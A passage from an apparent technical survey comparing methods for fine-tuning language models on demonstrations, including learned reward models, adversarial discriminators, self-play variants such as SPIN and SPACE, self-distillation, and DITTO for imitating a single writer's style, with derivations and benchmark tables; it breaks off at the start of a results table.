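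Using a separate reward model requires a reinforcement learning run and memory for a second model. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) estimate that if the reward model is as large as the policy, training takes as long as two SFT runs plus sampling, compared with one SFT run plus sampling for an implicit reward.

### A reward that explains the demonstrations

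Li, Zeng and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SPIF) look for the reward whose best policy would make the demonstrations most probable:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_E}\left[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y' \sim \pi}\left[r_\phi(x, y')\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another. The outer objective is the one SFT uses, and the inner objective is the one from which DPO is derived. The reward model's parameters $\phi$ affect the outer objective only through the policy that the reward produces.

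The inner problem has the exact solution $\pi_\phi \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_\phi/\beta}$. Its rescaling constant satisfies

$$\log Z_\phi(x) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[\frac{r_\phi(x, y')}{\beta}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Substituting both into the outer objective, and dropping a term that doesn't depend on $\phi$ or $\pi$, gives a game between the reward and the policy:

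$$\max_\phi \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_E,\, y' \sim \pi}\left[\frac{r_\phi(x, y) - r_\phi(x, y')}{\beta}\right] + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

So the comparison between demonstrations and samples follows from maximum likelihood, without any assumption that each demonstration beats each sample. The gradient for the reward model is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\left[\nabla r_\phi(x, y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\nabla r_\phi(x, y')\right]\Big)$$

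Each step raises the reward for demonstrations and lowers it for samples. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as length and number of examples, the gradient is zero when the policy's responses have the same average as the demonstrations on every feature.

If the reward can be any function, training against it has the same target as SFT, which is the demonstrators' own distribution. That distribution is the optimal policy for some reward, as long as the reference model covers the same responses. Any advantage over SFT must therefore come from limits on the reward function, the finite dataset, or the way training proceeds.

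In an example from Li, Zeng and colleagues, a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT gives the third response a probability of 100%. If rewards must lie between 0 and $R$, the bilevel solution gives it $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$, which is 58% when $R$ and $\beta$ are both 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in their experiments, and $R$ still at 1, the probability is 99.99%, which leaves almost none for the other two responses.

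### The algorithm, its guarantee and its results

The algorithm, Reward-learning Fine-Tune (RFT), runs for $T$ rounds. In each round it samples responses from the current policy, takes $K$ gradient steps on the reward model, and then trains the policy against the new reward. Because sampling is slow, all $K$ steps use the same samples.

The theorem for RFT bounds the squared gradient of the outer objective at the best step of the run:

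$$\min_{t, k} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla \ell(\phi_{t,k})\|^2\right] \le \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{TK}} + \frac{1}{T}\right)$$

A small gradient means that training is near a stationary point, which is not necessarily the best reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show what the policy converges to.

The proof assumes that RFT solves the policy's problem exactly in every round and that no response's probability falls below some floor. The constants in the bound grow as that floor drops. There are about $10^{153}$ possible sequences of 30 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of about $10^{-153}$ or less, which makes the bound too large to be a useful estimate of the error. The bound can still indicate how the error depends on $T$ and $K$, but the experiments with an explicit reward used $T = 1$, so the $1/T$ term does not shrink however long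 the reward model trains.

Those experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and a 1-billion-parameter one as the reward model. The researchers first ran SFT on about 160,000 preferred responses from Anthropic's HH (helpfulness and harmlessness) dataset. They then took the 10,000 responses that a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highest, and used them for either more SFT or RFT. RFT had the higher average score and beat both SFT models in direct comparisons, but the judge was the same 7-billion-parameter model that had selected the demonstrations. The result therefore shows that RFT learned that model's scoring criteria better than SFT did. The experiments ran only one round, so they do not test repeated resampling.

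The paper lists among its contributions a gain from 59.47 to 61.03 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which comes from an implicit variant called IRFT. Like SPIN, IRFT replaces the reward model with the policy's log ratio, but it samples more often. Its average gradient would be exactly the SFT gradient if it used fresh samples at every step and no logistic function, but in practice it uses a logistic loss and somewhat old samples. SPIN's average gradient also equals the SFT gradient, up to scale, at the start of each round.

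More frequent sampling made little difference. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, IRFT reached 61.03 after ten rounds, each on a fifth of the data, and SPIN reached 61.02 after two rounds on all of it. Over two rounds, SPIN gained 1.5 points, less than the 4.0 that Chen and colleagues had reported. Li, Zeng and colleagues attribute the smaller gain mainly to a newer version of the starting model, which already scored 31.9 on GSM8K, compared with 26.8 for the older one.

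### Quality or origin

Sun and van der Schaar worry that a reward model will tell demonstrations from samples by a favourite verb or a habit of formatting rather than by quality. They suggest replacing the demonstrations in the reward model's training data:

- The preferred responses are samples from the model after SFT on the demonstrations.
- The dispreferred responses are samples from the same model before SFT.

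Both sets then come from nearly the same network, so the differences between them should reflect what the model learned in SFT. The researchers tested the idea on harmlessness with GPT-2 and on helpfulness with Gemma 2B, using GPT-4's answers as demonstrations. They used the reward model to select the best of many samples from the SFT model, not to train the policy. It selected better responses than reward models trained on the demonstrations themselves.

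GPT-4 judged the selected responses better than the SFT model's ordinary responses on 68% of harmlessness prompts and worse on 18%. On helpfulness prompts, they won 93% and lost 3%. Against responses selected by a reward model trained on human preferences, they won 42% and lost 23% on harmlessness, but won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness. Part of the advantage over ordinary responses comes from extra computation, because each selected response was chosen from many samples and each ordinary response was a single sample.

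This reward model should learn $\log(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)$, the log ratio between the SFT model and its starting point. A developer already has both models and can calculate the ratio directly. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) uses the pretrained base model as $\pi_0$. After SFT, it computes the log ratio for each new response and uses it as the reward in PPO, without training a reward model.

The method extrapolates from SFT. If the KL penalty is measured from the SFT model, the exact solution is

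$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that SFT made twice as probable has its probability multiplied by a further 1,024 before rescaling. This helps if SFT moved the model in the right direction but not far enough. It also amplifies anything else that SFT taught, including the demonstrators' habits.

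### A discriminator for a closed teacher

The full adversarial loop works well with closed models because it needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. Chi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 students on 200,000 responses from GPT-5-Chat. In their method, GAD, the discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score. They train it with the Bradley-Terry loss, always treating the teacher's response as preferred to the student's.

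The student learns through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It writes eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO compares each response's score with the group's average. This removes the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ that a pairwise loss leaves in the scores. The student and discriminator each train for one warm-up epoch, in which the student does ordinary SFT, and then train jointly for two more.

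These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt and scored the responses against it.

| Model | Score, chat prompts | Score, Dolly prompts | Average tokens, chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 50.0 | 49.1 | 322 |
| Student after SFT | 50.6 | 48.2 | 319 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 439 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 51.7 | 49.8 | 329 |

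GAD beat SFT for all five students on all four sets of prompts, and human annotators also preferred its responses in most comparisons. A 14-billion-parameter student even scored higher than GPT-5-Chat, its teacher, but it is unlikely to be the better model. The student's responses to chat prompts were a third longer than the teacher's, which may have led the judge to score them higher. The extra length is also a sign of imperfect imitation, since length is among the easiest differences for a discriminator to detect.

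The balance between the student and the discriminator affects performance. A 3-billion-parameter student had a chat score of 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator and 48.9 with a 3-billion-parameter one. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, compared with 49.2 for SFT and 50.8 for the full method.

### A critic that reads both answers

Cai and colleagues replace the numerical score with a written judgment. In their method, RARO, a critic reads a question with an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either judges which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and the policy gets 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. One language model serves as both critic and policy, and GRPO trains the two roles together.

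The critic can call a tie, which gives both the critic and the policy partial credit. Without this option, once the policy is as good as the expert, the critic can only guess which answer is the expert's, and the policy's reward becomes random. The best tie reward for the critic in tests was 0.55, which means the critic should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% likely to be right.

The researchers tried three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), solving mathematics problems (DeepMath) and writing poems. GPT-5 judged each poem against an expert's. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for Countdown and a 7-billion-parameter model for the other two tasks.

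| Method | Countdown accuracy | DeepMath accuracy | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Up to three rounds of DPO on demonstrations and own samples | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The DPO method in the table is similar to SPIN. It draws new samples in each round and always treats the expert's answer as the preferred one. It did no better than SFT on any of these tasks, whereas RARO nearly matched training with a checker on Countdown.

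Much of RARO's advantage seems to come from letting the model reason. SFT trains the model to answer immediately, and the SFT model's Countdown accuracy stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens but 61.3% with 4,096. The experiment therefore supports using a separate reward model mainly for tasks where reasoning helps and the demonstrations don't include it.

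The critic remains useful after training. Using it to choose the winners in a knockout tournament between 16 answers raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. A discriminator can also help on tasks that have an answer checker. Wiliński and colleagues describe VARL, another 2026 method, which adds a discriminator to the checker's reward to keep the policy close to the demonstrations in respects the checker doesn't measure and to discourage it from gaming the checker.

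### When the policy outgrows its reward model

A discriminator learns which features separate demonstrations from the model samples it was trained on. If the discriminator then stays fixed, the policy can keep increasing its reward by exaggerating those features far beyond anything in the demonstrations.

Wiliński and colleagues observed this when they fitted PARED's discriminator once, after SFT, and then froze it. The discriminator gave positive weight to length, although the demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens. During training, the policy's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the discriminator scored a random policy response above a random demonstration about 92% of the time. In a matched run where they kept refitting the discriminator, responses stayed near 648 tokens, and the discriminator could barely distinguish them from demonstrations.

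The table gives the share of untied comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model to the original Qwen2.5-3B.

| Discriminator sees length? | Training starts from | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| No | SFT model | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Yes | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Yes | SFT model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

SFT alone scored 79.0%, so the frozen discriminator made the SFT model worse when its inputs included length. Without length as an input, freezing the discriminator barely lowered the score. Refitting the discriminator is one remedy, and removing the exploitable feature from its inputs is another. But a developer can remove only features that someone has thought of, and a discriminator that reads the whole text also has access to the rest.

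Chi and colleagues found the same failure in a discriminator of that kind. When they froze the discriminator, the student began writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps. When they updated it at every step, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

A weak KL penalty offers little protection. For the three responses with density ratios of 3, 1 and 0.2, a penalty with $\beta = 1$ leads exactly to the demonstrators' distribution if the reward is frozen but perfectly accurate. GAD's coefficient is 0.001, which would raise the ratios to the thousandth power and put practically all the probability on the first response. GRPO rescales the rewards, so the numbers would differ in a real run, but the penalty would still be far too weak to prevent this concentration. RFT's single round also leaves the KL penalty as the main safeguard. Best-of-N selection in *Inverse-RLignment*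 is less vulnerable to this problem because it can choose only from what the SFT model already writes.

Training the discriminator only on the latest samples can also lead it to reward a bad habit that the policy has mostly lost. Suppose the policy once began half its responses with flattery, training has cut that to 0.01%, and demonstrators do so 0.1% of the time. The density ratio for flattery, demonstrators over policy, is now 10. An accurate discriminator would give flattery a score of +2.3, the log of that ratio, and the policy could drift back. If half the policy samples used to train the discriminator come from the old policy instead, the ratio is about 0.004 and the score is −5.5.

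Several methods therefore keep old samples. RARO's critic trains on a mixture of new answers and a store of all earlier ones, so it doesn't forget what it has learned. Removing the store lowered DeepMath accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop in the paper's tests of individual components. PARED gives the initial data and recent responses equal weight when it refits the discriminator. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) focuses on the choice of samples and adds lasting comparisons to a GAD-style discriminator, while the student still learns from fresh responses.

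Training the discriminator partly on old samples also means that the policy keeps changing after it matches the demonstrators, because the discriminator still gives higher scores to responses that demonstrators write more often than the old policy did. In the three-response example, if half the samples came from the original policy, the scores would be 0.41, 0 and −1.10 when the policy matched the demonstrators. Training would then keep raising the probability of the first response above the demonstrators' rate of 60%.

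## Whether comparing against own samples improves on supervised fine-tuning

With unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough model, SFT ends at the demonstrators' own distribution. So does SPIN, if $\lambda$ is above 1/2 and every round reaches its minimum, and *SPACE* proves the same for its loss. Under these assumptions, sampling a rejected response for every prompt seems to add computation without improving the final model. Any benefit has to come from conditions that the theorems exclude but that hold in practice: datasets are small, models can't represent every distribution, and training stops early.

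### What the rejected samples add

The model's own samples contain no new information about what demonstrators write. To see what they do contribute, take the linear version of self-play, which raises the log-probability of demonstrations and lowers that of samples from the previous model $\pi_t$. Up to a constant, its loss is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

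The first term is the SFT objective, and the second rewards the new model for moving away from the old one. The first step of a round is still an SFT step on average, and the samples only add noise to it. Later in the round, the second term pushes the model further from its old behaviour in the direction of the demonstrators'. This can speed up a short training run, but it doesn't give the model a better target, and it can make the model overshoot the demonstrators' behaviour.

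SFT keeps raising a demonstration's probability until it reaches 100%, which encourages memorisation when demonstrations are few. SPIN's logistic loss limits this by giving a pair less weight as the demonstration's log ratio rises above the sample's. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight falls from 0.5 when the two ratios are equal to 0.12 when the demonstration's is 20 higher. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues could still improve a model that extra SFT epochs had made worse. A lower learning rate or stopping earlier can also prevent overfitting, so a fair comparison needs a well-tuned SFT run.

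### When the model cannot match the demonstrators

If no parameter setting reproduces the demonstrators' distribution, the choice of divergence determines which compromise the model makes. Suppose a letter has a greeting and a sign-off, each formal or casual. Demonstrators make both formal 60% of the time and both casual 40% of the time, but the model must choose each part independently.

The best model under SFT makes each part of a letter formal 60% of the time, so it mixes the two styles in 48% of its letters, although demonstrators never do. Minimising the KL divergence in the other direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_E)$, rules out mixed letters, and the best model always writes formal ones. Zeng and colleagues call this mode seeking and consider it preferable when the aim is to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others.

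SPIN doesn't remove the mixed letters in this example, even though it rejects them directly. If SPIN starts from the SFT solution, 60% of greetings and 60% of sign-offs are formal in both the demonstrations and the samples. Each choice appears as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones, so the average gradient is zero. The loss is also convex in this simple model's parameters, so the starting point is already the minimum.

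SPIN might find an improvement in a large network, where the loss surface is more complicated. But the choice of divergence is unlikely to explain a difference between SPIN and SFT, because the convergence proof by Li and colleagues measures SPIN's progress with $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, the same divergence that SFT minimises. SPIF and methods with a separate discriminator do have different targets.

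### Errors that build up over a response

SFT trains the model to continue text that demonstrators wrote, but when generating a response, the model has to continue its own text. If it makes a serious mistake on one token in a thousand, about 26% of 300-token responses will contain at least one, and the model has had no training in how to recover. In reinforcement learning, imitation by supervised training is called behaviour cloning, and the classic worst-case bound on its error grows with the square of the number of steps. The growth is quadratic because a longer response has both more chances for a mistake and more later steps that a mistake can spoil.

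Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenge this pessimism in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They analyse the loss that SFT uses and show that the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward and the complexity of the policy class stay under control. A simpler calculation shows why length can drop out. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution to the model's over whole responses, then

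$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] \;\le\; \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, the model's average quality is at most 0.1 below the demonstrators', whether responses have 30 tokens or 3,000. However, $\delta$ is the total divergence over all tokens. If the divergence is 0.01 per token, a 300-token response has $\delta = 3$, and the bound exceeds 1, which guarantees nothing. Zeng and colleagues also note that the favourable result assumes exact minimisation of the SFT loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. They know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance.

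Even where errors build up, SPIN only partly corrects them. The usual fix in robotics is to let the learner act and then ask the expert what to do from the resulting position. In SPIN, the demonstrators never see the model's samples, so the loss lowers the probability of what the model wrote after its own mistake but supplies no better continuation.

### The case for a simpler reward

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) similarly ask why developers get better results by fitting a reward model to comparisons and then running reinforcement learning than by fitting the policy directly. This is puzzling because the extra stage can lose information from the data, and sampling from the policy cannot add any. If the reward models and policies under consideration correspond one to one, both methods lead to the same policy.

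They find the most support for an explanation based on a gap between generation and verification. On many tasks it is easier to recognise a good response than to write one, so a fairly simple reward model can learn what matters from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

Their experiments concern human comparisons, but the argument also applies to demonstrations. It suggests that a separate discriminator can have an advantage over SPIN, because it can be simpler than the policy. SPIN's reward is the policy's own log ratio, so learning the reward is as hard as learning the policy. This is consistent with the results of Cai and colleagues, whose critic beat SFT while repeated DPO against the model's own samples did not.

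It is also possible to improve on SFT without using the model's own samples. Zeng and colleagues cite work that applied a method from inverse reinforcement learning to a fixed set of demonstrations, without any new sampling. The method performed well and kept its outputs diverse.

### SPIN and SFT on the same demonstrations

Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and tested them on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The table gives each model's average score across the four benchmarks, with the self-play model scored after three rounds.

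| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.24 | 63.16 | 72.91 |
| SFT | 64.88 | 64.30 | 73.29 |
| SPIN | 64.78 | 64.47 | 73.35 |
| SPACE | 65.70 | 64.81 | 73.62 |
| SPIF | 66.67 | 65.53 | 74.02 |

SPIN and SFT scored nearly the same. SPIN was behind SFT on all three models after its first round and needed its second and third rounds to catch up. SPACE scored slightly higher than SFT, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, which is useful evidence because a different group developed it. SPIF, the paper's own method, beat SFT by 0.7 to 1.8 points. The scores come from five random seeds, but the paper doesn't report how much they varied.

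SPIF also had much more training than a short SFT run. It trained for three epochs per round, on 50,000 pairs of a demonstration and a sample in the first round and 100,000 in each of the next two, for a total of 750,000 pairs counting repeats. SFT would need 15 epochs to train on as many demonstrations, and the paper gives only one SFT result per model. After a single round, SPIF's lead over SFT was 0.7 points on Qwen3-4B and less than 0.2 on the other two models.

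All four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. They are weak evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model's own responses are honest, safe and useful to the person asking. They could also miss the main effect of self-play, which is meant to change what the model writes.

SPIN does better on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution. It scored 86.3 with Qwen3-4B, against 85.7 for SFT, and 39.1 with Mistral-7B, against 36.9. SPIF scored 88.6 and 40.4 with the two models, respectively.

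### Whether self-play needs fewer demonstrations

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* claims that T-SPIN can match SFT with a quarter of the data. Starting from Zephyr, the SFT model that Chen and colleagues also used, T-SPIN averaged 42.56 over ten benchmarks after two rounds on 50,000 demonstrations. Two epochs of SFT averaged 40.65 with the same 50,000 demonstrations and 42.01 with the full 200,000.

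T-SPIN's lead over the larger SFT run comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a minimum word count. T-SPIN scored 27.0 on it, against 19.3 for SFT. On the other nine benchmarks, SFT was ahead by an average of 0.24 points, though after five rounds T-SPIN led on those nine by 0.3 points.

A more basic problem with the claim is that Zephyr had already been through SFT on UltraChat200k, so the T-SPIN model had in effect trained on all 200,000 demonstrations before training on its quarter again. The experiment on the Mistral-7B base model is a fairer test of data efficiency. There, T-SPIN trailed SFT after two rounds, 43.32 to 44.17, and overtook it only in the fourth. It finished at 45.02, so the claim holds for Mistral-7B, but T-SPIN needs more rounds than the headline comparison suggests.

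*SPACE* reports higher scores from two rounds of its method on up to 50,000 demonstrations than from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 100,000 to 400,000. The largest SFT set is the 200,000 demonstrations duplicated, so the flat SFT curve from 200,000 to 400,000 shows only that repetition didn't help.

The same group wrote both papers and used eight benchmarks in common, so their results can be compared. These are the averages over those eight, with self-play measured after five rounds. SPIN has two figures, one from each paper.

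| Method | Demonstrations | From Mistral-7B | From Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.6 | 43.1 |
| SFT | 200,000 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| SPIN | 50,000 | 47.2, 47.5 | 44.6, 45.7 |
| SPACE | 50,000 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| T-SPIN | 50,000 | 51.0 | 48.9 |

SPACE and T-SPIN roughly match or beat SFT with a quarter of the demonstrations, while SPIN falls well short and ends slightly below the untrained Mistral-7B. The SPIN scores reported in both papers also give a rough idea of the noise. After five rounds starting from Zephyr, SPIN scored 22.9 on IFEval in one paper and 11.8 in the other. After two rounds starting from Mistral-7B, its GSM8K scores were 39.7 and 32.9. A half-point lead in an average score could easily disappear in another run.

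One control in the SPACE paper does suggest that fresh samples help. When the researchers trained the first round for more epochs on fixed samples, performance levelled off below what two epochs on new samples achieved in the second round. The second round had no more pairs than the first, because SPACE doesn't carry old samples over. In the similar test of SPIN, the second round did have more pairs.

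But fresh samples are not enough on their own. The same paper also tested self-play with IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log ratios. Starting from Mistral-7B, the ten-benchmark average was 48.42 both before training and after five rounds. Starting from Zephyr, it fell from 44.88 to 44.76.

### Letting the model teach itself from a demonstration

Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get a training signal on the model's own text without rejecting any of it. The same model plays two roles. As the student it sees only the prompt $x$, and as the teacher it also sees a demonstration $c$. The student writes a response, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token in that response, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In its basic form, the loss for one prompt is

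$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the demonstration is "Canberra". The student begins "The capital of Australia is" and assigns 55% probability to "Sydney" and 40% to "Canberra". The teacher, given the demonstration, assigns 95% to "Canberra", so the student learns what to write at that point in its own sentence. SFT would train only on the one-word answer. If the student's sentence ended in "Sydney", SPIN would lower the probability of the whole sentence, including the five correct words before "Sydney".

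This method has a different optimum from SFT. With one demonstration per prompt, the student's target is what the model would write after reading the demonstration. That target may keep the model's own wording and change only the content, so training should disturb the model's other abilities less than SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues report higher accuracy than SFT on new skills and new knowledge, with much less forgetting. In another experiment, one model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

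The teacher's quality is limited by how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. If the model can't use the demonstration there, the student has nothing to learn, whereas SFT can still raise the demonstration's probability directly. The student may also pick up phrases that make sense only with the demonstration in the prompt, such as "the example above".

### Sampling and training time

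In the SPACE experiments, each round took 0.83 hours of sampling and 3.20 hours of training on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Five rounds took about 20 hours, including about four hours of sampling.

The paper doesn't report a training time for SFT, but it can be estimated roughly from the computation per demonstration. If a forward pass takes one unit, a backward pass takes about two, so SFT takes three. SPACE takes eight, because it runs both passes on two responses and also runs the reference model forward on each. If responses are of similar length, two epochs of SFT would take about 1.2 hours on 50,000 demonstrations and 4.8 hours on 200,000. T-SPIN takes nine units because it trains on three responses without a reference model, so it needs slightly more computation than SPIN but less memory for models.

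Self-play therefore needs fewer demonstrations but more computing time. If people took ten minutes to write each demonstration, another 150,000 would require 25,000 hours of work, which makes 15 extra hours on one machine trivial by comparison. In these experiments, though, the demonstrations came from ChatGPT, and a developer with access to such a model can generate more of them about as easily as sampling from the model being trained.

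Self-distillation also needs new samples during training, plus a teacher pass over a longer prompt, so it costs more than SFT as well.

### Choosing between them

SFT is the better first choice when more demonstrations are cheap to collect or the model hasn't yet learned from the ones available. It takes the least compute, and the original version of SPIN has no consistent advantage over it. Chen and colleagues and NVIDIA's team reported gains over SFT, but later comparisons were mixed.

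Self-play becomes more attractive when demonstrations are scarce, SFT has stopped helping and computing time is available. Among the newer losses, SPACE has the broadest support, since a second group also found that it had a small advantage over SFT. The evidence for T-SPIN and SPIF comes from their own developers. Most of SPACE's gain arrives in the first two rounds, so a developer can test it with about eight hours of machine time before committing to more. None of these experiments used fewer than ten demonstrations from one person.

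A separate reward model suits tasks where good answers are easier to recognise than to write. Self-distillation suits a capable model that has to learn something new without losing what it already does well.

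## Aligning a model to one user from a handful of demonstrations

The self-play experiments used tens of thousands of demonstrations, but someone who wants a model to write emails in their style will provide a handful at most. A model trained with SFT on so few texts soon memorises them, and putting them in a prompt often doesn't remove the generic chatbot tone. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO for this situation. It can work with fewer than ten demonstrations because it keeps generating new rejected responses to compare them with.

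### How DITTO works

DITTO starts from a model that already follows instructions. With the published settings, it runs as follows:

1. Run SFT on the demonstrations until the loss is close to 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for each of the person's tokens. The model has then picked up some of the style without memorising the texts.
2. Sample ten responses from the current model for each demonstration's prompt.
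3. Train the model with DPO for ten steps, on batches of about 24 comparisons. The SFT model from step 1 serves as the reference model throughout.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated model, and keep the old samples.

DPO training lasts 40 steps, so there are four rounds of sampling. The comparisons come from an assumed ranking. With $\mathcal{D}_E$ for the demonstrations and $\mathcal{D}_t$ for the samples from round $t$, numbered from 0, it is

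$$\mathcal{D}_E \succeq \mathcal{D}_t \succeq \mathcal{D}_{t-1} \succeq \cdots \succeq \mathcal{D}_0$$

In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with a sample from the current round. Another 20% pair a demonstration with an older sample, so that the model doesn't return to faults it has already corrected. Shaikh and colleagues call these replay comparisons, after the reinforcement learning practice of training on stored experience.

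The remaining 10% of pairs compare a newer sample with an older one. If demonstrations were the only chosen responses, the loss would lower the probability of everything except a few texts, which encourages memorisation. Comparing samples with each other provides a graded signal, because a second-round sample can rank below a demonstration but above a first-round sample.

### From seven texts to thousands of comparisons

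With seven demonstrations and ten samples for each, every round yields 70 comparisons between a sample and a demonstration. The number of comparisons between rounds grows much faster. For one prompt, ten samples from one round and ten from another form 100 pairs, so seven prompts give 700 pairs for any two rounds. Four rounds can be paired in six ways, which gives 4,200 pairs in total.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs available in round four | Share of each batch |
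|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Sample from the current round | 70 | 70% |
| Demonstration | Sample from an earlier round | 210 | 20% |
| Sample from a later round | Sample from an earlier round | 4,200 | 10% |

Training draws about 960 comparisons (40 batches of 24) from 4,480 possible ones, some more than once. Supervised fine-tuning has only the seven texts to train on, but the extra comparisons add no information about the person.

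The comparisons in the top two rows assume that the demonstrator writes at least as well as the model. This assumption is easier to accept for one person's style than for, say, mathematics, because the person's own writing defines the target. A model may write a clearer email than its user and still be worse at sounding like that user.

The comparisons in the bottom row assume instead that each round improves the model. Shaikh and colleagues say they can't guarantee this, but they found that models tended to improve. In their own tests, though, the model's win rate was 3.4% lower after the second round than after the first, so labels that ranked its new samples above the previous ones would have been wrong on average. These pairs make up only a tenth of each batch, which limits the damage.

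### Imitating 20 authors

The main experiment tested whether DITTO could imitate particular writers. Shaikh and colleagues took ten authors from CMCC, a collection of students' emails and blog posts on controversial topics, and ten from CCAT, a collection of news articles. They trained a separate Mistral 7B model for each author on seven texts and tested it on prompts outside the training set. They gave GPT-4 a text by the author and two generated texts, and it picked the generated text closer to the author's writing.

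The baselines included SFT, SPIN and few-shot prompting, which puts the author's seven texts in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. These are the average win rates.

| Method | Model | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without examples | Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 18.1% |
| Prompting without examples | GPT-4 | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Few-shot prompting | Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 40.4% |
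| Few-shot prompting | GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN | Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | Mistral 7B | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Each figure is a method's average win rate against the six others, so the win rates in each column average 50%. DITTO's 71.7% therefore covers all six opponents, not just few-shot GPT-4. Its lead over each baseline was statistically significant, except over few-shot GPT-4 on emails and blog posts.

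DITTO beats SFT partly because it fails less often. On emails and blog posts, SFT's win rate ranged from 18% to 86% depending on the author, while DITTO's stayed between 58% and 82%. Without the two authors for whom SFT did worst, DITTO's average lead shrinks from about 15 points to 8.5. The researchers chose the training settings using one author from each dataset, so SFT might have done better with settings tuned to each author.

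GPT-4 is an imperfect judge of style. When Shaikh and colleagues asked it to distinguish an author's text from another person's text on the same topic, it was right 82% of the time. When the other text came from GPT-4 without examples, it was right 99% of the time. Since GPT-4 detected chatbot text more reliably than differences between human authors, it may have rated DITTO's output higher partly because it sounded less like a chatbot. However, GPT-4 also has a known tendency to favour text that resembles its own, which would help the prompted GPT-4 baselines.

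### The email study

To avoid relying on GPT-4's judgment, Shaikh and colleagues ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students who were used to prompting language models. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two demonstrations for each of two of them. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed almost half of it.

For the other two tasks, participants compared emails from five methods without knowing which method had produced each one. One method was a prompt that the participant had written and refined. Each participant judged 20 pairs, for a total of 320 judgments, and each method appeared in 128 of them.

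| Method | Model | Comparisons won |
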